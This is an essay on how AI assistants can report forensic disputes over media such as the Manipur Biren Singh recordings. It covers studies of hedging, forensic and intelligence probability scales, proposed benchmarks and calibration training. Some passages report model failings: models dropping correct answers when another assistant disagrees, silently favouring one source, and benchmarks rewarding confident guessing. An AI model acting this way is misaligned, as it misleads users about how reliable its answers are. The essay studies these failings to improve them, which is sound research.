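Experts often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, participants read a short text containing a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

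Across the four online experiments, the sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. The sentence also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21, while the range hardly lowered it at all. The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate made the rate seem slightly less certain but did not detectably lower trust.

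The experiments mostly compared a precise statement with a vague one, so they are weak evidence that numbers work better than words. The range showed readers that the unemployment figure might be out by about 5 per cent, while the sentence left them to guess how far out it was. Words can be precise too. "Both sides accept that the clip was cut, but nobody has settled whose voice it is" shows a reader which point is agreed and which is still in doubt.

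A token hedge may have no effect on readers. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated" to a number, readers didn't see the number as any less certain. The phrase "appears to be", which chatbots often use in their verdicts on photographs, may have as little effect.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague messages that agreed over two equally informative messages that conflicted. People also found the conflicting sources less credible. When the outcome was bad, the preference was weaker and people split almost evenly.

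People's aversion to conflicting information may also depend on seeing it beside vague information. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes an experiment in which people strongly avoided conflicting information when choosing between the two, but treated both alike when comparing either with a smaller but certain reward. Someone who reads a single answer about a disputed clip has no vaguer version to compare it with, so a reported conflict may put them off less than Smithson's results suggest.

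An assistant could please many readers by blending two conflicting verdicts into one vague statement, but it would hide what they most need to know, such as that only one laboratory had the original file.

### Hedges in AI answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some groups, a randomly chosen half of its answers contained a hedge.

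| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge helped people reject wrong answers. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Neither made the AI useful in this test, since people without it did at least as well. But the AI was wrong half the time, which would be hard to make up for with wording.

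Participants also explained the two hedges differently. Those who saw the impersonal one more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5 per cent, against 41.3), while those who saw "I'm not sure" more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7 per cent, against 7.4). When laboratories disagree, an assistant can use this difference to show where its doubt comes from. "The university could not tell whose voice it was" attributes the doubt to the evidence, and "I found no published report on the longer recording" attributes it to the search, whereas "I'm not sure whether it's him" could mean either.

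Strong hedges can make people discard an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is not. An assistant with moderately good evidence that a clip is authentic would greatly understate that evidence by opening with "I'm not sure".

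The word "possible" is a poor choice for two more reasons. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models interpret most probability words much as people do, but that interpretations of "possible" varied more than those of any other expression. The word also conveys very little, since almost any clip could be fake.

Readers can misunderstand percentages too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or a medicine dose. Some versions carried a confidence label, a percentage (85 or 30) or a list of sources. People initially trusted the answers with percentages least, though the differences were small. Across all the confidence formats, people rated "high confidence" answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and "low confidence" ones 3.62, a very small difference for such different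 claims. Whether the answer turned out to be right mattered far more, and people lost more trust after a confident mistake than after a cautious one.

Interviews with eight users may explain part of this. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, how closely the answer followed its source, or a sign that the system had already checked. Some switched between meanings in the same interview. Someone who reads "85 per cent confident that this recording is genuine" could conclude that 15 per cent of the recording is fake.

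More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to medical questions, with uncertainty shown for the whole answer, each step of reasoning or each word. The word-by-word version made people agree with the AI more, and the step-by-step version made them check other sources less. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. An assistant that gave a separate percentage for every laboratory finding might look rigorous but discourage the user from opening the reports.

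### Three established formats

Forensic scientists, intelligence analysts and climate scientists have each developed standard terms for uncertain conclusions.

The 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) includes a scale for describing how strongly findings support one proposition over a stated alternative.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI wording |
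|---|---|
| 1 | Do not support one proposition over the other |
| 2 to 10 | Weak support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support |

On this scale, Truth Labs' ratio of 13.28 gives moderate support to the proposition that Singh is the speaker rather than another man. The format makes each examiner name two propositions, so a reader can see at once when two laboratories have answered different questions. It also rightly leaves out any laboratory that declined to compare the voices. But it doesn't provide a way to combine two reports, and many laboratories don't publish a ratio.

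An assistant that borrows the terms should say whose they are. In ENFSI's alternative wordings, "much more probable" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, but on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale it means 100 to 1,000.

American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which distinguishes the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in that judgement. Confidence depends on how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

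The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has likelihood terms too, but they cover different ranges.

| ICD 203 term | Meaning | IPCC term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
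| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85 per cent chance "very likely", but a climate scientist would call it only "likely". Few users know either profession's definitions, so when the exact probability matters, the assistant should give the number along with the word.

More distinctively, the IPCC rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. The two ratings distinguish a question that few people have studied from one that many have studied without agreeing, whereas "uncertain" could describe either.

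ICD 203 is probably the most useful guide for reporting a forensic dispute, because it separates likelihood from confidence. A conflict between examiners often lowers confidence in the likelihood estimate without changing the estimate much. An assistant might say that a video is likely to be authentic, and then, in a separate sentence, that this judgment rests on one examination of a compressed copy. ENFSI's terms are better for reporting what a single examiner found.

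The IPCC's agreement rating is the riskiest of the three to borrow. It was designed for large bodies of research, and with only two laboratories, "low agreement" is just a formal way of saying that experts are divided. It also doesn't fit the disagreement over the speaker in the Manipur recording, whom one laboratory identified and another could not.

### Why "real" and "fake" are not enough

anlen and Wojciak advise the makers of detection tools to move beyond the labels "real" and "fake", because AI-generated content isn't necessarily deceptive. A video with a synthetic voice-over may be perfectly accurate. They also report that fact-checkers often struggle to interpret confidence scores, so replacing the label with a number doesn't solve the problem. When tools conflict, WITNESS's rapid response team explains how the experts examined the file and what might have affected the results, such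 as background noise.

An assistant can easily follow this advice by replacing "fake" with "AI-generated", "cut" or "filmed two years earlier", and "real" with "unedited" or "his voice". These terms add little length and are harder to misread.

Blunt labels like "fake" have some merit because people use them when they ask whether something is real. If an AI system generated a whole video of an explosion that never happened, "fake" is accurate and an assistant has no reason to avoid it. The labels fail when "is this real?" covers several questions with different answers, as it usually does when experts disagree.

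### The parts of a good answer

anlen and Wojciak note that there are no settled guidelines for what detection tools should tell their users, and the same seems to be true of assistants reporting on disputes. The evidence so far supports seven parts.

1. The best current judgement comes first. Many people will read no further, and two opposing quotations at the top would pull the rest towards the middle.
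2. The answer names the question it settles. "The clip has been cut" and "the voice is his" need separate sentences.
3. It says who found what, and for whom. Naming only one side's client would hint at bias on that side alone.
4. It explains why the findings differ. A worse copy, a different excerpt or a stricter standard tells the reader how seriously to take the conflict.
5. It says what nobody disputes. People who hear that experts disagree may assume that they disagree about everything.
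6. It gives the date of the evidence. A screenshot of the answer may circulate long after a new report has overtaken it.
7. It says what would settle the matter. ICD 203 similarly asks analysts to identify developments that would change their uncertainty. If the answer later changes, the user will already know why.

Not every answer needs all seven. If two laboratories have the original file and agree, the fourth part disappears.

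### Three replies about the Manipur recordings

Suppose a user asks in early December 2026 whether the Biren Singh tapes are real. This reply is falsely certain:

> No. Forensic analysis has shown that the Biren Singh tapes are manipulated, so they aren't genuine evidence of anything he said.

The first half of the second sentence has support, but the rest doesn't follow from it, because a recording with cuts can still contain his voice. An assistant that had found only the Truth Labs report could make the opposite mistake and answer that the tapes are 93 per cent certain to be genuine.

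The next reply is empty:

> Forensic experts disagree about the Biren Singh tapes, with some analyses supporting their authenticity and others raising concerns. It's best to consult several sources and draw your own conclusions.

This answer would fit almost any disputed recording if the name were changed. It leaves the user to draw conclusions without the necessary facts, which the assistant could have supplied in a few lines.

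This one is adequate:

> The forensic findings published so far point towards the voice on the 48-minute recording being N. Biren Singh's, but they don't settle it. Truth Labs, a private laboratory working for the Kuki group that went to court, said in January 2025 that the speaker was Singh "with high probability". India's National Forensic Sciences University, working for the Supreme Court, said in March 2026 that it could not determine whose voice it was. It found editing but no sign of AI. I've found no laboratory that says the voice is someone else's. The two laboratories disagree about whether the edited sound is good enough for comparing voices. The recording has been cut, as both sides in court accept, but that doesn't show whose voice it is. The Kuki group's lawyer says only the voice of the person recording was removed. In April 2026 the court ordered the university to compare a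 longer copy with known samples of Singh, though the government's lawyer says that copy is altered too. As of early December, I haven't found a published result on the voice. The most useful new evidence would be that result or a check of exactly what the cuts removed.

The reply leaves out the 93 per cent figure and the count of 41 alterations, because neither means much without another paragraph of explanation.

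The answer should keep the phrase "point towards him", even though the editing may have left the Truth Labs comparison worth very little. A weak finding can still point towards Singh, and the third paragraph explains why this one may be weak. Without the phrase, "could not determine" would sound like a finding in his favour.

### Whether the assistant should give its own probability

The argument for giving a number is that words are ambiguous, as the two meanings of "very likely" show. A number also lets people check later whether the assistant was well calibrated. Models don't seem to do worse with numbers than with words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models trained to express their confidence in numbers scored 0.78 to 0.81 for how well the numbers matched that confidence, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for a version that used words.

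But a model can report its confidence faithfully and still be too confident. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes it as well established that language models make assertive statements where the evidence calls for hedging. A percentage from an assistant can also look like a forensic result, and once somebody posts "AI says 80 per cent", readers may mistake it for a third laboratory's verdict.

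If the editing of the Manipur recording reduces the weight of Truth Labs' comparison, so that the true likelihood ratio is between 3 and 13.28, the probability that Singh is the speaker depends mostly on what someone believed before the comparison.

| Before the comparison | With a ratio of 3 | With a ratio of 13.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 85% |
| 50% | 75% | 93% |

An assistant could defend almost any probability from 25 to 93 per cent that the speaker was Singh, but its choice would mainly reflect its starting assumption. The adequate reply therefore states which conclusion the findings favour without giving a probability.

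Where the evidence is better, a number is more useful. For the invented video of the minister with the envelope, "about 95 per cent" would be a reasonable answer. The assistant should then say what has that probability and that the figure is its own estimate. A reasonable rule is to give a number when the user asks for one or has a decision that depends on it, and to give a range or explain the problem when reasonable starting points lead to very different results.

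### How short the answer may be

The adequate reply runs to about 200 words, which is too long for a smart speaker and longer than many people will read on a phone. Length may also mislead readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

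Those explanations argued for the AI's own answer, though, and some of the extra words were padding. An extra sentence saying that another laboratory could not identify the speaker gives readers a reason to doubt the answer. In the study, wording that matched the model's internal confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") did help. The researchers estimated this by selecting responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, and did not run a live test.

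A short reply can keep most of what matters:

> The clip has cuts, but nobody has settled whether the voice is Singh's. One laboratory identified him, another couldn't tell, and I've found none that says it's someone else.

This answer leaves out the clients, the dates and the pending comparison, which the user can ask about. An answer is too short if people would naturally misunderstand it, so this one has to keep the distinction between the cuts and the voice. "The clip has been edited" is shorter and true, but a user who heard only that would probably conclude that the recording was fake.

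### Breaking news

In the first hours after a clip appears, there may be no forensic report, or only one detector score from a poor copy. There is a case for declining to judge at this stage, because most of the major errors in Full Fact's test occurred then, and confident errors damage trust the most.

But people decide whether to share the clip during those same hours. If the assistant says nothing, they have only the caption to go on. It can at least report what is missing, for example that no examiner has published a finding, that the earliest copy it found is two hours old, or that nobody has confirmed where the clip was filmed.

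The answer should mention a single detector result but give it very little weight. Suppose 10 per cent of pictures like this one are fake, and a classifier with a likelihood ratio of 8, the best in Rettinger's tests, flags this picture. The chance that it is fake rises to about 47 per cent. "A detector says it's fake" would leave most readers far more certain than that. A better wording is "One detector flagged the picture, but it also flags some genuine ones, and I've found no other checks as of 3 p.m."

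### When the user insists on yes or no

A user may read the adequate reply and respond, "Just tell me, yes or no." That isn't unreasonable, since they may have to decide in the next minute whether to forward the clip, and an assistant that keeps adding qualifications can seem evasive or condescending.

A forced answer hides doubt. The two Czech voice examiners, who could not answer "inconclusive", rated their certainty as low for nearly all their errors. But a user who gets only "yes" from an assistant sees no such rating.

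The assistant can often give the user the yes or no they wanted by splitting the question: "Has somebody edited the clip? Yes. Is it Singh's voice? Nobody has settled that." If the user really wants to know what to do, the assistant can often answer directly: "Should you post it as proof of what he said? No, not yet." For the minister's video, "yes, almost certainly" is a good reply.

An assistant may shorten its answer when a user presses it, but it should keep the same judgement, because pressure is not new evidence. If it moves from "unsettled" to "yes" only because the user asked a third time, the user learns that it gives in to pressure but nothing new about whether the media is authentic.

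### When a named person has a lot to lose

If an assistant wrongly says that a voice admitting to a crime belongs to a particular person, that person may lose a job or face violence. This is a reason to apply a higher standard before linking anyone to a recording, and to attribute every identification to whoever made it.

But a higher standard, if applied to everyone, would help the powerful most. Ministers and generals have the most to lose from an authentic recording, so recordings of them would face the most doubt, which comes close to giving them the liar's dividend automatically. Wrongly dismissing a recording also harms people, such as the victims of whatever it documents. In Manipur, people on both sides of the question have a great deal at stake.

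The stakes should change what the assistant says and how carefully it checks, but not how probable it thinks something is. When a recording of a public official is already before a court, the assistant should report that the voice has been identified as his, which laboratory identified it, and the reasons for doubt. It should also distinguish "this is his voice" from "he did what the voice describes", because people exaggerate and lie in private too.

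The case is different for a private person in a clip that has just gone viral, because the public usually has much less need for a name and a tentative identification can do damage that no correction will undo. An assistant can discuss whether the clip shows signs of AI generation and decline to say who might be in it.

The person who made or shared a recording may be in more danger than the person recorded. anlen and Wojciak recommend that explanations of detection results leave out information about who made or shared the content. Whoever recorded the Manipur meeting reportedly cut out his own voice to protect himself. An assistant can explain that this may be why the recording has cuts, but it should not help a user identify him.

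## How could this behaviour be tested?

Most of the tests described so far give a model a file and check whether its verdict is right. An assistant could recognise every fake in these tests and still write the empty reply about the Manipur recording. Reporting a dispute is closer to summarising web pages that contradict each other, which researchers have tested a good deal since 2025.

### Existing tests of conflicting sources

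*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collected 458 questions, each with about nine search results. Expert annotators sorted the questions by why the results differed, and each type had its own expected kind of answer. A language model then graded whether answers were of the expected kind. The table shows the share that were for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, first with an ordinary prompt and then when it had to name the type of conflict before answering.

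| Type of conflict | Questions | Expected answer | Ordinary prompt | Naming the type first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | Direct, with no added doubt | 78% | 75% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the partial answers, not a debate | 83% | 83% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Neutral summary of the views | 36% | 73% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | Uses the newest information, ignores false sources | 74% | 76% |

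Naming the type of conflict helped most where sources held opposing views. With the ordinary prompt, the model tended to give only one view or lean heavily towards one. Where there was no conflict, the score fell slightly, by about six questions. That could be chance, but a model that has to look for disagreement may also hedge where there is none.

These expected answers only partly fit forensic verdicts. "Somebody edited this clip" and "this is Singh's voice" are compatible, so they would count as complementary information. When verdicts conflict, the scheme allows a neutral summary or removing a false source. For the invented video of the minister, a neutral summary would be false balance, and leaving out the examiner with the compressed copy would hide a real finding. A grader using these categories might mark an answer wrong for mentioning that finding and explaining why it carries little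 weight.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, combined several problems in each of their 500 questions. A question might concern a name that several people share, so up to three answers can be right, and some of the documents supplied with it are irrelevant or deliberately falsified. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B met this standard 33 per cent of the time when it read all the documents together. It did worse when one right answer had more supporting documents than another, because it tended to omit the one with fewer. In a forensic dispute, the extra documents supporting one view may all repeat a single laboratory's report.

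A third test measures whether an answer acknowledges conflict at all. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against every source. A claim is conflicted if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it, and a lower share of conflicted claims is better. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports from contradictory web pages, 51 per cent of its claims were conflicted. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute information lowered that by only one percentage point.

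The metric may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that a sentence of the form "A reports X; B reports Y" can break into two claims that each take one side. The adequate reply about Manipur attributes its findings this way, so it might score badly. The method also gives every source equal weight, so a blogger with a screenshot counts as much as a laboratory with the raw file.

### What sways a model

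A model may also choose one of two conflicting sources without telling the user that the other exists. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes this failure, and other recent experiments show what can influence the choice.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people and places. Most preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the prompt showed a social media user's claim twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, even though the same user had made it both times. When the prompt listed two users' names above a single copy of the claim, the models still favoured the government's, so repeated text influenced them more than the number of people making the claim.

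Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models estimate a figure from a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed. One source sometimes gave an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too small for a study of 2,400 accounts. The models identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time when they reviewed that claim on its own, but within the chats, impossible statistics added about three-quarters as much influence as valid ones. An instruction that named the exact checks to make led three models to rely much less on impossible statistics, but also less on valid ones. So a model might be able to explain what is wrong with deriving a likelihood ratio from a chi-square test but still repeat Truth Labs' figure when it summarises the Manipur dispute.

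None of these tests is designed around forensic reports. They don't vary which copy of a file each examiner had, or test how a model handles a report from a specialist who examined a file and could not reach a conclusion.

### A proposed test

The design below is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it. It needs two sets of disputes.

The first contains disputes that later evidence settled, such as an original file, a confession or a very strong finding. Hansen's photograph qualifies because specialists compared it with the raw file. So does the question of whether anyone edited the 48-minute Manipur recording, because the side relying on the recording admitted the cuts. The question of whose voice it is doesn't qualify yet. For each dispute, the testers would:

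1. choose a date before the dispute was settled and collect the reports, denials and news articles that were public by then;
2. remove later corrections from those pages and turn off the model's web search;
3. ask about each issue separately, such as whether anyone edited the clip and whose voice it contains;
4. compare the probability that each answer conveys with what the later evidence showed.

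The second set contains unsettled disputes, so testers can't score the answers for truth but can score them for fidelity to the reports. They would first list the key facts, covering who examined which file and for whom, what each examiner concluded, and what nobody disputes. Each answer then gets one score for the share of key facts it includes and another for the share of its claims that the reports support. The empty reply about Manipur does well on the second score because it makes so few claims, but it includes almost none of the key facts.

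The key facts should be narrow. When experts checked claims in AI-written news for Wilde and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, mostly because they differed over how strictly to apply the standard. They might disagree, for example, over whether "most states" was justified. A narrower fact, such as "The university gave no opinion on the speaker", leaves less room for disagreement.

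An answer can include every key fact and still give a poor report as much weight as a good one. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) makes the same point about political topics, and measures emphasis through features such as where an argument appears and how fully the answer develops it. For forensic disputes, readers could also say which conclusion the answer favours and how strongly. A panel of examiners would give their own views on the same reports, and the test should accept any answer within the range of those views.

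### The Brier score

For settled disputes, the Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from the truth. The outcome is 1 if the clip was fake and 0 if it was authentic:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of a fake − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

| Stated probability of a fake | If the clip was fake | If it was authentic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
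| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A model that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A calibrated model that always answers either 80 or 20 per cent is on the correct side of 50 per cent four times in five, so it averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If it exaggerated by rounding its answers to 100 and 0 per cent, it would score 0 four times in five and 1 the rest of the time, for a worse average of 0.20.

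A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell fake clips from real ones. If half the clips in the test are fake, a model that gives every clip a 50 per cent chance of being fake is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score separates that model from the one that scores 0.16, but it also depends on the share of clips that are fake. If only 10 per cent were fake, a model that gave every clip a 10 per cent chance would score 0.09 without telling any of them apart. Testers should therefore compare each model, on the same clips, with a constant guess equal to the share of fakes.

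The score also depends only on the probability in the answer. A model could give the correct conclusion a probability of 80 per cent and still cite a laboratory that doesn't exist to support it. Answers about settled disputes therefore need the fidelity scores too.

A sound estimate can also score badly on a single case. In early 2025, when only the Truth Labs report was public, an assistant could reasonably have put the chance of cuts in the Manipur audio at 25 per cent, and it would have scored 0.56. Comparing its estimate with those of examiners who see only the same early material could be fairer than judging it with hindsight.

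### Cases that differ in one detail

Some errors show up only when a tester changes one detail and asks again. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, did this with yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law. They kept a model's first answer and then told it, in separate runs, that either an anonymous assistant or a specialist assistant disagreed and gave no reason for disagreeing. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10 per cent of its correct answers when the assistant was anonymous and 16.9 per cent when it was a specialist.

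A test for forensic disputes could use four kinds of change.

| What changes | What a good model does |
|---|---|
| The politician's party | Gives the same answer |
| Who paid the laboratory | Names the client, and makes the same allowance whichever side paid |
| One report against one becomes five against one | Moves a lot if the five are independent, and not at all if four only repeat the first |
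| The user says the answer is wrong | Keeps its answer unless the user brings evidence |

The assistant may state the same probability when the party changes but word its answer differently, so graders should compare the wording too. Two studies of political bias offer criteria for this. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) includes hedging that favours one side, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists unequal labels for sources, such as "the respected analyst" for one and "the partisan blogger" for the other.

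The case of five reports against one should be tested in two versions, one where all the reports are independent and one where four of the five repeat the first. If each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of its conclusion and the starting probability of a fake is 50 per cent, five independent reports of a fake against one of an authentic clip give odds of 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent. In the second version, there is effectively one report on each side, so the probability should stay at 50 per cent. A model that gives 80 per cent in both versions is counting reports without accounting for where they came from.

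The last change also needs two versions, one in which the user only applies pressure and one in which the user supplies the raw file. A model that never revised its answer would do perfectly on the first but fail the second. Tang and Lin give a formula for when revising yes-or-no answers raises accuracy. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, the model must change its wrong answers at more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times the rate at which it changes its right ones. At 90 per cent accuracy, the rate must be more than nine times as high. In 100 cases, a model that abandoned 5 per cent of its 90 right answers would have to correct 45 per cent of its 10 wrong ones to break even.

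None of the five models in the main test met that standard when a specialist disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Claude Opus 4.8, one of four newer models in a smaller test, met it. In these experiments, the disagreement came from another assistant, so pressure from a user might have a different effect.

### Turning prose into a probability

Most answers about disputed media don't state a probability, so testers have to infer one from the wording. They could ask the model for a percentage afterwards, but the user never sees that figure, and it may not match what the answer conveyed.

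A dictionary of probability terms is more consistent, but the choice of dictionary affects the score. The middle of the range for "very likely" is 87.5 per cent on the American intelligence scale and 95 per cent on the IPCC's. If an assistant calls a clip "very likely fake" and it turns out to be authentic, the Brier score is 0.77 using the American scale and 0.90 using the IPCC's.

The best method is probably to show each answer to a few dozen people and ask what probability it conveys that the clip is fake. They shouldn't be asked for their own estimates, because those would also depend on their priors. Some people will reply that the answer conveys no probability. In settled cases, testers could count that reply as 50 per cent, so that a model can't avoid being scored by never committing itself.

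### Human and model graders

Paying people to grade thousands of answers is expensive, so most researchers use a language model instead. The grader that Cattan and colleagues used agreed with people on 89 of 100 answers, which is accurate enough to detect large differences between systems but not small ones.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model graders were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, while human graders were not. A grader with that bias would reward false certainty. A grader could also be biased towards caution if its instructions give credit for acknowledging conflict and it accepts any vague caution as acknowledgement. Those results come from 2024 models, so testers should check their own grader by writing a confident and a cautious version of several answers and confirming that both versions of each answer get the same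 fidelity score.

The sample gradings in a grader's instructions can also distort the results. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples showing mostly accepted answers raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark without bringing the grader closer to human judgement. Examples showing mostly rejected answers did not cause this distortion. The paper suggests balancing the examples and averaging over at least four different selections of them.

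Human grading isn't perfect either. Wilde and colleagues reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had called true and an AI grader had called false. In 60 per cent of these, the AI grader was right or the claim was ambiguous.

### How many cases it would take

Suppose a model leans the right way in 16 of 20 settled disputes. The usual margin of error for that 80 per cent is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) = 0.175

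The true rate could therefore be about 17 points higher or lower, from roughly 62 to 98 per cent. With 100 cases the margin is about 8 points, and with 400 it is about 4. A test needs about 290 cases per model to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing an 80 per cent model from a 70 per cent one. Probably no one has collected that many well-documented, settled disputes.

Asking the same question about one dispute ten times shows how much the model's answers vary, but it adds little else because it still covers only one dispute. Ten different questions about the Manipur recordings aren't independent cases either, because they rely on the same few reports.

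Paired cases need a smaller sample, since each dispute serves as its own comparison. Suppose changing the party alters the verdict in nine of 60 pairs, and eight of those changes favour the same party. If party made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. Finding no changes in 60 pairs would be reassuring, but the true rate could still be almost 5 per cent.

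### Cases the model already knows

The argument over Hansen's photograph has been online since 2013, so a current model's training data very likely includes the outcome. The model may therefore answer from memory, regardless of what the reports contain.

Testers can check whether a model is able to answer from memory by asking it the question without the reports. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 27 per cent on an older benchmark, FaithEval, both with and without the documents. On their own questions, it scored only 6 per cent without documents. Any dispute that a model can resolve from memory should be removed from the test for that model.

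Changing the names and places in a real dispute has limited benefit, because a model could still recognise a prizewinning picture of two dead children in an alley. Testers can invent whole disputes, as Schuster and colleagues invented people, but invented documents tend to resemble one another. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a synthetic benchmark whose documents followed templates, which allowed a simple program of fixed rules to get a perfect score. It reports that after the researchers reworded the documents more naturally, their own system did worse than a single call to a language model. Invented forensic reports should therefore be as varied and awkward as real ones.

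The safest method is to question models before anyone knows the answer. Testers could ask several models today whose voice is on the Manipur recording, store the replies, and score them if later evidence settles the question. Settling it might take years, but the models could not have learned the outcome in training.

### Disputes that nobody settles

A test built only from settled disputes would be biased, because a photographer who has the raw file can produce it, while a forger has good reason to stay silent. Suppose that 1,000 clips are in dispute and half are fake, and that later evidence settles 30 per cent of the disputes over authentic clips but only 10 per cent of those over fakes. The test would then contain 150 authentic clips and 50 fakes. A model that labelled every clip authentic would be correct on 75 per cent of the test clips but only 50 per cent of all 1,000.

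The settled cases are probably easier too, because the noisy phone recordings that examiners struggle with often stay unresolved. Testers can limit this problem by reporting results separately for each medium and for each way a dispute was settled. They should also allow for some recorded outcomes being wrong. When Liu and colleagues checked 50 of their method's apparent errors, 28 came from wrong or outdated labels in the benchmark. If 5 per cent of the outcomes in a forensic test were wrong, a model that was always right and always certain would score 0.05 instead of 0.

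Researchers could avoid much of this by creating the disputes themselves. They would record, edit and clone a range of clips, document each step, and send different copies to several laboratories. The clips would be less natural than real leaks, and the laboratories' fees would limit how many clips researchers could test. But the researchers would know whether each clip was authentic, even when every laboratory answered "inconclusive", and which copy each laboratory had.

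## How could a model be trained to do it?

Test scores can also serve as rewards in training, as long as the model trains on one set of disputes and is tested on another. Researchers have several methods for bringing a model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right, and have tried them on trivia, mathematics, news forecasts and biology. None of these experiments trained a model to report conflicting forensic verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence about disputed media.

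### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only raise a score, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable model that says "I don't know" when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so the tests can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on them directly.

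*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), an expanded version of an earlier paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16 per cent right but only 20.8 per cent wrong, because it usually declined to answer. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini.

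Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for errors to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75 per cent, an error costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer can then expect:

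0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

It does better to decline.

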